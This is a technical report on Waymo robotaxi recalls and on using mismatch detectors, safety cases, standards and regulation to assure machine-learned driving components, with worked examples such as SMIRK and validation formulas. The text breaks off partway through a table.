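Robotaxis encounter real floods, roadworks and police officers with nobody at the wheel, so their failures reveal problems that remained after pre-release testing. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the clear leader in robotaxis in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). It filed several recalls in 2025 and 2026. In these recalls, Waymo notified the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, of a safety defect, then changed the software or restricted where the cars could drive, without sending them to a workshop.

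Waymo supplies the accounts in the recall reports that NHTSA publishes. The reports on flooding, the spring's freeway roadworks and school buses describe what the cars detected and did, but not the monitors inside the cars. They give no detector scores, alarm thresholds or counts of alarms on uneventful trips, so they contain no field results for a mismatch detector. Readers can only infer from the cars' behaviour what such a detector could have caught.

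A car may fail to recognise a hazard, recognise it but respond badly, or respond well at first and then lose track of it. The company's repair may also fail. Mismatch detectors are best suited to failures of recognition, but most of the Waymo cases also involved another kind of failure.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because any of them might slow for such water on faster roads without stopping.

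The car recognised the floodwater but failed to respond to the hazard. A mismatch detector would probably have added little, since an alarm about an unusual scene is less informative than detecting the floodwater itself. It might have helped if the car was unsure how deep the water was, because an alarm could have been a reason to assume the water was too deep. The recall report doesn't explain how the software weighed that uncertainty.

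It also doesn't explain why the defect affected only faster roads. The software may have avoided stopping in fast traffic because of the risk of a rear-end collision.

Waymo first narrowed the cars' operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads with a higher risk of flooding. This requires a weather forecast and a map but no learned detector. NHTSA replied that Waymo still had to describe a final remedy.

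About a month later, videos showed two Waymo cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta. The company suspended service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Either the interim restrictions failed, or they didn't cover those streets, which may have been slower than the roads in the recall.

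### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes between April and November 2026, despite several repairs. The spring figures in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn figures come from the later recall, as described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

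| Date in 2026 | Reported entries | What Waymo had already changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 | 1 | No earlier repair reported |
| April 19 | 5 | No earlier repair reported |
| May 18 | 7 | Freeway restrictions and operational changes, begun after the April entries |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | New software in every driverless car by the end of June |
| November 9 | 3 | Narrower operating conditions from November 6 |

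The six April entries were in Phoenix, where the cars didn't recognise signs closing the ramps and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the San Francisco Bay Area in May, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to NHTSA's report, the cars failed to recognise the roadworks, responded wrongly because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

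Elliot Slade, a passenger on a trip through roadworks in May, told CBS News that there were construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). A mismatch detector might not have given this scene a high score, even though a person would find it alarming.

A score for the whole scene could easily have missed a closure sign beside a ramp. A local score would have been more likely to detect it if such signs were rare in the training data. Cones are common on American roads and probably common in Waymo's recordings, so the unusual feature in May may have been their arrangement across the lane. All of this is inference. Where the cause was a wrong priority, even a perfect detector would have helped only if its alarm could overrule the planner.

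The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's new software improved the recognition of roadworks, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be driving through them. The company also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a closed zone. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on June 25.

Eight more entries followed between October 1 and November 6. After Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving, three more cars entered closed lanes on November 9. Two days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, both for testing and for carrying passengers. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes the department calling the cars an "imminent hazard". The ban will remain until Waymo shows that its corrective action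 works.

Waymo also stopped its freeway service in other states. On November 19 it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, and it was still working on the final remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn entries.

The June repair clearly didn't solve the problem, but the counts aren't enough to determine whether the repair reduced it. That would require knowing how many closed lanes the cars met before and after the repair, and how often they handled them correctly. The failure of the November 6 restrictions is easier to interpret, because they were meant to keep cars out of these situations and three cars got into them within three days.

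In a related incident on November 6, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were running a traffic break, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that police do this to clear debris or slow drivers before an accident scene. Any single image of the scene may look like a freeway with police cars on it, because the unusual part is the weaving, which takes several seconds. A detector that scores the movement of surrounding vehicles would probably have had a better chance of flagging it than one that scores separate images.

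The dates also suggest that these failures weren't independent. All 13 spring entries happened on three days, and in November three cars drove into the same closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Cars with the same software are likely to misread the same cones in the same way, which makes one mistake more dangerous. But if a monitor or a remote worker notices the first car among the cones, the operator can close that stretch of road on every car's map. Later cars could then get minutes of warning instead of seconds, depending on how closely they follow. A detector can therefore be useful even if it reacts too late to help the first car.

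### Stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars began passing school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release dated August 20 that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September.

Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car that had correctly stopped or slowed for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. The less important goal of staying out of the bus's way overrode the reason for stopping.

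A mismatch detector that compared camera images with the training data would probably have raised no alarm, because school buses looked the same before and after the software update. A detector that monitored the software's internal predictions might have done better, since a prediction that a stationary bus was about to move would have been unusual under the old release. But if engineers refitted the detector to the new release, as they normally should, it might have learned to treat such predictions as ordinary. A fixed rule against moving while the stop arm is out seems a more direct protection than either detector.

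Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. The recall report doesn't explain how that monitoring works. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. Waymo began installing the corrected software on November 5, 44 days after the first event, and finished on November 17. In the meantime, it received 12 citations for the behaviour. The usefulness of an early warning from the fleet therefore depends on how quickly people recognise a pattern, test a repair and decide whether to restrict the cars while they wait.

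The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the violations continued after the repair. The Austin school district documented 19 violations in all, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin district's letter to Waymo described a car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road, and complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

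In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

A majority of violations after the repair shows that the problem continued, but the rate may still have fallen. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the repair and the inquiry. If the repair had made no difference and the fleet had stayed the same size, about 85% of the violations would have come after it. The later violations may also have a different cause. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* explains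 that the inquiry covers this possibility too.

### An officer hidden from view

On May 8, 2026, a Waymo car approached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. Tiền Phong gives the sequence from the recall documents, and the Italian site TecnoAndroid, in *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, gives the date:

1. The car recognised an officer's signal to stop, and stopped at the line.
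2. Vehicles crossing the junction blocked its view of the officer.
3. The junction ahead cleared, and the car moved off although the officer had not signalled it to go.
4. It collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction.

Waymo concluded that its software didn't reliably retain an officer's signal once the officer was out of sight. This failure is probably the hardest of these cases for an image-based mismatch detector to catch. When the car moved, its cameras showed a clear junction with no officer, which is a more ordinary view than the one that had made it stop, so the mismatch score could have fallen even though the danger had increased.

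A detector with a longer time window might have reacted to an officer who vanished from the middle of a junction without walking away. This is speculative, because large vehicles often hide people from a car's cameras, so the disappearance may not have looked unusual. The planner needs to store the officer's instruction and have a rule for when it expires. If it never expires, the car will block the junction after the officer has left, but if it expires after a few seconds, a long lorry can cause the same collision again. The car could also wait until it sees the officer again or a remote worker confirms that it may go.

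Waymo completed a software update on November 6, about six months after the collision, and filed a recall of all 4,488 vehicles on November 19. Waymo knew of no other collision with this cause. The recall came less than two weeks after the update, so the public record is too short to judge whether the repair works.

### Objects the software did not detect

An older problem is a better candidate for mismatch detection. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with barriers such as chains and gates, because the software sometimes failed to detect thin or nearly stationary objects. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that nobody was hurt and that Waymo had installed the fix in every affected car months before the 2025 recall.

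In these cases the car failed to recognise an object in front of it, so a separate detector could in principle have detected what the main model missed. A local score would again have been more likely to detect it, unless the chain was so faint in the sensor data that it looked like a shadow or a crack.

The Dallas Observer describes another possible case, a video in which a Waymo car appears to run a red light. Waymo said the light was heavily dimmed. If so, this was a covariate shift. A detector that scored each traffic light separately could plausibly have detected the change. The car would then have needed a sensible fallback, such as treating the light as red until it had better evidence.

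### When every car needs help at once

Driverless cars often rely on remote workers when their software is uncertain, which works only if few cars need help at the same time. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 affected many cars at once. CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that Waymo's problems in the city have included robotaxis shutting down during the outage and traffic disruption during the Fourth of July fireworks.

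A simplified example shows how a change that affects many cars at once can overwhelm remote staff. Suppose 500 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds to answer. On average, about four workers are busy, so a team of ten can cope easily.

Then the power fails across the area. After every three minutes of driving, each car reaches a junction where the traffic lights are out and requests confirmation before crossing. The operator would need about 71 workers to answer without delay. The ten on duty can answer 20 requests a minute, so each of the 500 cars gets an answer only once every 25 minutes, driving for three of them and standing still for 22. At any moment, about 60 cars are moving and 440 are blocking junctions or waiting near them.

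No car in this example has made a recognition error. A mismatch detector could be right every time it flagged an unlit junction, and more accurate detection would only increase the number of requests. Testing one car at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because the other 499 cars cause the delay.

The operator can avoid much of the queue by making one decision for the whole area. Once a few cars have reported unlit signals, a worker could authorise every car in the area to treat those junctions as all-way stops, or redirect cars that have not yet entered it. The cars also need a safe fallback for when nobody answers. The June freeway repair made this more important because it expanded remote assistance, and large roadworks can also produce many requests at once.

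### Crash rates and rare situations

In June 2026, Waymo reported on its safety page that its cars' rate of crashes causing serious or worse injuries was 92% lower than human drivers', according to Engadget. By November, Rivers was citing a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the cars became safer, because the definition of a serious crash, the cities included and the human benchmark can all affect the result.

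Both comparisons come from Waymo. The basic method is to compare a fleet's crashes per mile with a human rate for similar driving. The choice of human rate strongly affects the result, so a fleet that drives mostly on city streets needs a benchmark from city streets, and the crashes in both groups have to meet the same severity threshold. Waymo describes its benchmarks as statistically comparable, but an outside reader would need the mileage, the crash definitions and the adjustments for location to check that claim.

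The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. The rate can fall while accidents increase if mileage grows faster than crashes. The analysis is useful independent evidence of the trend, but it doesn't establish how Waymo compares with human drivers.

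Even if the 95% figure is exactly right, robotaxis could still fail repeatedly in one rare situation. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes per billion miles, both in general and near closed lanes. A robotaxi has five per billion in ordinary driving, and one mile in 100,000 is near a closed lane. If the robotaxi is 100 times as dangerous as a person there, those miles add only 0.1 serious crashes per billion miles overall. Its total rises from 5 to 5.1, which is still 94.9% below the human rate.

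A large total mileage is limited evidence of safety in rare situations, because few of the miles may involve them. Waymo's driving system had driven more than 100 million miles by the time of the 2025 school bus investigation. If one in every 100,000 of those miles was near a closed lane, the system would have had only about 1,000 miles of experience near closed lanes.

Crash rates also omit dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. Crash counts exclude the car that passed a school bus in Austin while a student was in the road, and the 11 autumn freeway entries. Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if the entries were independent, the chance of a collision could be as high as 24% per entry at the 95% confidence level. Cars that entered the same roadworks provide less evidence because their entries were not independent.

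A crash count can include crashes in which the software detected the danger. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle in Santa Monica. According to Waymo's account in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If that account is right, a mismatch alarm when the child appeared would have added nothing. Driving more slowly past the parked vehicle might have helped, but the car would have had to anticipate a hidden pedestrian.

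Waymo judged its cars' behaviour in a rare situation, passing school buses, separately from their average performance. Its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and still chose a recall even though the cars' behaviour had caused no collisions. An operator that wants to know whether a detector helps likewise needs to count alarms, misses and safe passages separately for each kind of situation. The freeway ban makes this more important, because a fleet that leaves the freeways can change its average crash rate without getting better at recognising a closed lane.

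## Safety cases and standards

A low average crash rate can't show that a robotaxi handles closed lanes safely, so its developer has to argue this from other evidence, usually in a safety case. If the argument relies on a mismatch detector, the developer also has to show that the detector works and that the vehicle responds safely to its alarms. Most standards for automated vehicles call for such an argument and let the developer choose the method.

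### How a detector enters the argument

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the car does not drive at full speed in fog denser than its training data cover". The claim rests on stated assumptions, for instance that the camera is clean. Engineers break the claim into smaller ones, attach evidence to each, and ask what would defeat it. For a car that slows down after a mismatch alarm, part of the argument might look like this:

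| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector raises an alarm within a second of entering dense fog | Recorded and staged drives in fog | A kind of fog that hardly changes the score |
| The car slows down after every alarm | Closed-loop tests | A planner that overrules the alarm |
| The lower speed is safe in that fog | Stopping distances compared with visibility | A wet road that lengthens the stopping distance |
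| False alarms are rare enough | Alarm counts from ordinary drives | Alarms that cluster on one busy road |

A high AUROC supports only part of the first claim.

Hodge and colleagues describe two uses for mismatch detection in a safety case. Before release, the frequency and accuracy of detection can be part of the criteria for accepting the software. In operation, the detector can show that an assumption no longer holds, perhaps because a city has changed its road layout. Engineers may then have to retrain the main model and the detector, and revise the safety case. The detector can be less reliable for this second use, because a sudden fivefold rise in a fleet's alarm rate gives engineers a reason to investigate even if they don't trust any single alarm.

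### A worked example with stop signs

BSI, the British national standards body, published a worked example of the international specification ISO/PAS 8800 in January 2025. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows a model that finds traffic signs in camera images. The argument develops in stages:

1. Engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles.
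2. They turn this into requirements for the model. It must detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres, and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. A further requirement limits false detections.
3. They combine these requirements into one test score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. It must stay there in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.
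4. They collect data, train many versions of the model and choose one.
5. People who did not develop the model create a separate set of images and test it.

Each translation needs its own justification. At 15 m/s and ten frames a second, a car receives about 53 frames while it covers the last 80 metres, so missing a sign in 5% of them would usually be harmless. But a model could also reach 95% detection by finding 19 signs in every frame and always missing the twentieth. Justifying the step from frames to signs therefore requires evidence about how misses cluster. Hawkins also notes that engineers have to convert image errors into metres to justify the 0.90 threshold.

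The data have gaps too. The car is for British roads, but the training images came from German ones, so the engineers removed signs that Britain doesn't use. The set had about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign. The listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage make 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 cases across the 43 kinds of sign, which is more than the number of images. Some combinations are impossible, and the engineers added synthetic images where real ones were scarce, but many cases could still have had no real photograph.

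In verification, the chosen model met the 0.90 requirement only up to a haze setting of 0.5. Hawkins suggests that engineers could respond to such a finding by requiring the system to work only up to a certain level of fog. The car would then need to recognise when the fog exceeds that level.

The design already has a place for such a check. Software that prepares the camera images can reject any that are too dark, too noisy or affected by camera damage, and a rejection could trigger a safe state in the wider vehicle.

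The following addition is an illustration and does not appear in Hawkins's example. A mismatch detector could sit beside those simple checks, with requirements of its own:

- It rejects at least 95% of images with haze above 0.5.
- It rejects no more than 1% of images taken in permitted conditions.
- It delivers its result before the planner uses the frame.

Without a limit on false alarms, the detector could break the requirement it is meant to protect. Suppose the sign model detects stop signs in 97% of ordinary frames, the detector wrongly rejects 3% of those frames, and the two errors are independent. If the car ignores rejected frames, it has a usable detection in only about 94% of ordinary frames, below the required 95%. The engineers could instead keep those detections and slow the car, but they would then need evidence that slowing doesn't cause rear-end collisions, a danger that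 Hawkins mentions for false stop-sign detections.

The training images came from a different camera than the British car's, and the argument assumes that the two cameras are comparable. Before release, engineers could use the same detector to score images from the car's camera against the training images. A large mismatch would be evidence against that assumption.

Hawkins presents the example as a single pass through a process that would normally repeat many times. The example shows how to build the argument but is not evidence that a particular car is safe.

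### The SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case, along with the code and data behind it, for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

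SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a voluntary method from the University of York. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Together they produce 34 pieces of evidence and argument. The top claim in SMIRK's safety case is that the pedestrian-recognition software satisfies the safety requirements assigned to it within the ODD. The argument assumes that an earlier hazard analysis assigned the right requirements.

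SMIRK decides whether to brake as follows:

1. The radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder scores that part of the image, and a high score marks the object as unfamiliar.
4. Simple rules check that the result is plausible, for example that the pedestrian isn't flying.
5. The car brakes if the combined evidence is strong enough.

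An alarm from SMIRK's mismatch detector prevents emergency braking instead of triggering it. This is meant to avoid "ghost braking" for something that isn't a pedestrian, but a false alarm can leave a real pedestrian unprotected. Once the detector has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly. Borg and colleagues judged that a human driver could still brake for a missed pedestrian but could not prevent a sudden unnecessary stop. That reasoning would not apply to a driverless car.

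The detector also can't help when the network overlooks a pedestrian, because it examines only objects the network has found. An early version scored the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not distinguish simple shapes from pedestrians. The final version scores only the area around the object, so it is much less able to detect that the car has left the ODD. The team switched it off for objects within 10 metres, where its scores were unreliable.

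Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 new simulated images. The table compares the network with and without the autoencoder.

| Measure and limit used in the test | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Detections within 80 m, at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m, at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m, at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
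| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections, so the safety case depended on the autoencoder. Within 80 metres, the autoencoder removed 307 false detections and added 2,762 misses, or nine for each false detection removed. The complete system still passed all four tests.

By the published counts, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were images of a male road worker. The other two human figures in the test images were a woman in business clothes and a child. The training images showed two men and a woman in office or casual clothes, so the detector may have missed the road worker simply because his clothing was unlike theirs.

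All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. If each figure appeared in about a third of the images at that distance, SMIRK missed roughly 8% of the images of the worker there. It did not formally fail, because the 7% limit applied to all pedestrians together. Borg and colleagues checked the limit separately for children, whose miss rate was 0.81%, well below the limit. But a car is likely to meet road workers on rural roads, and this result would seriously challenge the claim that SMIRK recognises people whatever their appearance.

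The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes, but it still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which hit them at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. In the other, braking reduced the speed from 11 to about 3 m/s. Both scenarios count as passes because the requirement was to start braking, and the safety case does not include a claim that braking always prevents a collision.

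Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator produced little variety beyond what they put into it, that all pedestrians gave the same radar signal, and that they didn't analyse how the argument would change for a real vehicle. They warn against ever using SMIRK in one. Their work is good evidence that a team can write a detailed safety case around a mismatch detector, but weak evidence that such a detector would make a real car safer.

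### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract makes them compulsory. None of them requires every developer to install a learned mismatch detector, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Document | What it asks for | Possible role for a mismatch detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | A search for known and unknown scenarios that lead to hazardous behaviour | Finding candidates for unknown scenarios |
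| ISO/PAS 8800 | An argument that the risk from AI errors is acceptable, with re-evaluation during operation | A safety mechanism, or a source of field data |
| UL 4600 | A safety case with independent assessment, including what happens when the vehicle leaves its ODD | An indicator that a claim is no longer true |

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera model misreading a scene. In the process that Borg and colleagues summarise, developers test the hazardous scenarios they know about and then search for unknown ones. They add each new scenario to the known ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet scenarios they haven't found. The 2022 edition also covers monitoring in the field. A mismatch detector could make the search for unknown scenarios more efficient, although it would overlook hazards that resemble the training data.

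*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 21448 and the older ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, to AI. Its introduction states that uses of AI vary too much for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptable risk, so it offers guidance to help developers construct an argument for each project. One clause covers operation, including field data, periodic re-evaluation of the argument, and retraining. The specification also applies to AI used as a safety mechanism, which seems to include a learned mismatch detector that can stop the car. A developer who adds such a detector would therefore have to justify it too.

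ISO published the specification in December 2024, and that is still the published version. A proposed second part on general requirements never became a full project. ISO's catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* lists 16 March 2026 as the date the committee abandoned it. Under ISO's general rules, a publicly available specification lasts three years and the committee can extend it once, so a decision on the 2024 document is due by about the end of 2027.

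UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a developer to argue that the whole product is acceptably safe, not just the learned model. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the safety case. For example, if a developer claims that a robotaxi will meet an unfamiliar kind of obstacle at most once per 10,000 km, but the fleet's confirmed alarms show five per 10,000 km, the developer should review the claim even if no car has crashed.

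### The UN regulation and reporting duties

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the June vote in Geneva as approving the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the vote to 24 June. But the vote did not make the rules law.

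In a legal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still describes the text as a draft. It will count as adopted when a six-month period ends on 30 January 2027, unless more than one fifth of the participating countries object, and would enter into force the same day. It would then bind manufacturers seeking approval in the countries that apply it. The United States does not belong to the 1958 agreement that the regulation falls under.

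The forum also approved a parallel Global Technical Regulation under a separate agreement, to which the United States does belong. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the regulation's main requirements as a safety case, a safety management system, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. Countries have to write these rules into their own law before manufacturers must follow them.

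Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* summarizes the draft. Manufacturers must show that their simulators and other test methods are credible, and auditors examine the safety management system. Vehicles must record safety-relevant data, and manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences" to the authorities.

The rules build on a 2019 UN framework document, under which an automated vehicle should detect when it is outside its operational design domain (ODD) and bring itself to a low-risk state, such as a stop. A manufacturer could do much of this with a map, a clock and a rain sensor. The document should not be read as requiring a learned mismatch detector, although one could help with conditions that are hard to measure directly. UN working groups are also preparing guidance on the evidence that manufacturers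 should provide, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). That guidance may settle how much weight an approval authority gives to a detector's scores.

Reporting rules usually apply after a specific event, such as a crash or the discovery of a defect. In the United States, a manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect, and a 2021 NHTSA order required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Such reports show little about how well mismatch detectors work, because they leave out false alarms and hazards that a car passes by luck. To judge the detectors, regulators would have to ask for alarm counts and samples of uneventful driving.

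### Rules for robots

ISO 10218:2025 is a voluntary standard for industrial robots and doesn't cover robots in homes or hospitals. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the complete installation. The standard concentrates on protective measures such as emergency stops, limits on speed and force, and a safe distance between the robot and people. These measures should work whether or not a scene resembles the training data, so a mismatch detector could add to them but not replace them.

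The EU Machinery Regulation is binding law and applies from 20 January 2027. For machines with some autonomy and "self-evolving" behaviour, it requires control systems that keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at any time. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record data about the safety-related decisions that software-based safety systems make, and the data must remain available for a year.

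These requirements limit what the machine does, and the regulation doesn't prescribe a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. A robot that stays within a fenced area may comply even if it can't recognise a strange object there, as long as its other protections deal with the resulting risks.

The regulation could still affect a mismatch detector directly, because it requires an outside body to assess certain safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. A detector that can stop a robot might count as such a component, but one that only advises an operator probably wouldn't. It is also debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a model that stops learning before sale. Developers may therefore have a reason to treat a detector as an optional extra, which would avoid the assessment but also prevent them from relying on the detector in the safety case.

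If the European Commission cites a voluntary standard for the regulation, a machine that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The authorities can still challenge that presumption.

### Whether a safety case confirms what its authors believe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may give less attention to evidence that it isn't. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

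SMIRK shows how a smaller version of this problem can occur even in careful work. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the tests used a limit of 3%. The complete system's result was 2.3%, so it passed the test despite failing the written requirement. Without the autoencoder, the network would have met the 1% limit but failed the limit on false detections. The discrepancy may be a simple mistake, but it favoured the conclusion the team was trying to support.

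Independent review is the usual answer to Leveson's criticism, and both UL 4600 and the UN rules include outside scrutiny. SMIRK's verification engineers had no part in developing the network, yet they reported success against the looser limit, which suggests that separate testers are not enough. Reviewers also need to compare each test with the original requirement and propose defeaters missing from the safety case. Open publication helps because anyone can check SMIRK's numbers, but companies may resist it. Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners were so concerned about liability that the team removed most traces of who had contributed what.

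Field evidence is harder for the people who write a safety case to control. The quick failure of Waymo's November freeway restrictions is an example. But field evidence arrives after people have been exposed to the risk, and the manufacturer often collects it. Stefano Ammirati of the international motoring federation FIA makes a related point in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, describing the UN rules as the start of an evolving framework and not the final validation of the technology.

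Leveson's criticism applies most strongly when the people who write a safety case also approve it and then file it away. A fixed list of tests would leave less room for persuasive writing, but it would also omit many of the unfamiliar situations that mismatch detectors are meant to find. It is better to agree beforehand which results would invalidate each claim, and to give someone outside the project the authority to withdraw approval when those results appear.

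## How to validate a detector before and after release

Agreeing in advance which results would stop a release is useful only if someone then runs tests that could produce those results. Cheap tests on recordings should come first, since they can expose a poor detector before anyone takes it to a track or a road. The example below is a robotaxi whose runtime monitor contains a mismatch detector and triggers a fallback. The rates are illustrative, but the method would be the same with measured ones.

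### State the hazard and the requirement

Engineers should describe the hazard as an event on the road, such as "the car hits an object standing in its lane", not as an error inside the software. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) criticises existing monitors for predicting a component's errors instead of breaches of the whole system's safety requirements. An alarm that comes too late for the fallback to prevent the breach should count as a miss.

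The failure rate then depends on four quantities:

- L is the number of dangerous encounters per km.
- f is the chance that the main model errs in such an encounter.
- m is the chance that the monitor misses that error.
- b is the chance that the fallback fails after an alarm.

The car fails if the main model errs and either the monitor misses the error or the fallback doesn't work:

failures per km = L × f × (m + (1 − m) × b)

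Suppose the car has one dangerous encounter per 10,000 km and the main model errs in 10% of them. Without a monitor, that is one failure per 100,000 km. With m = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the bracket is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the rate falls to about one failure per 270,000 km. A perfect detector with the same fallback would still allow one failure per million km.

False alarms can also cause crashes, so engineers should add a × h to the formula, where a is the number of false alarms per km and h is the chance that each one causes a crash. Suppose the car stops unnecessarily at each false alarm, and one such stop in 1,000 leads to a crash. At one false alarm per 100 km, the total is one failure per 73,000 km, which is worse than having no monitor. In this example, the monitor makes the car safer only if false alarms are rarer than about one per 160 km.

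Many false alarms only delay people, so the requirement needs a separate limit on false alarms. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas, 2022) proposes reporting the hazard that a monitor removes, the hazard that remains, and the loss of useful operation.

A developer that requires at most one failure per million km could allow m = 5%, b = 4% and one false alarm per 1,000 hours. Writing down these limits can be enough to stop a project. If the fallback fails one time in ten, the car can't meet the requirement even with a detector that misses nothing, because false alarms add to the harm from those failures.

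### Measure misses on the main model's own errors

In the formula, m is the share of the main model's errors that the monitor misses. Testing the monitor alone on a general collection of strange images doesn't measure this. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) analyses the general case of a program and a checker that watches it. It concludes that the checker's coverage, the share of errors it catches, can't be defined without specifying which program it checks.

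Averaging over conditions can also give the wrong answer. Suppose half of the dangerous encounters happen in clear weather and half in fog:

| | Clear weather | Fog | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model errs | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Monitor misses the error | 10% | 50% | 30% |

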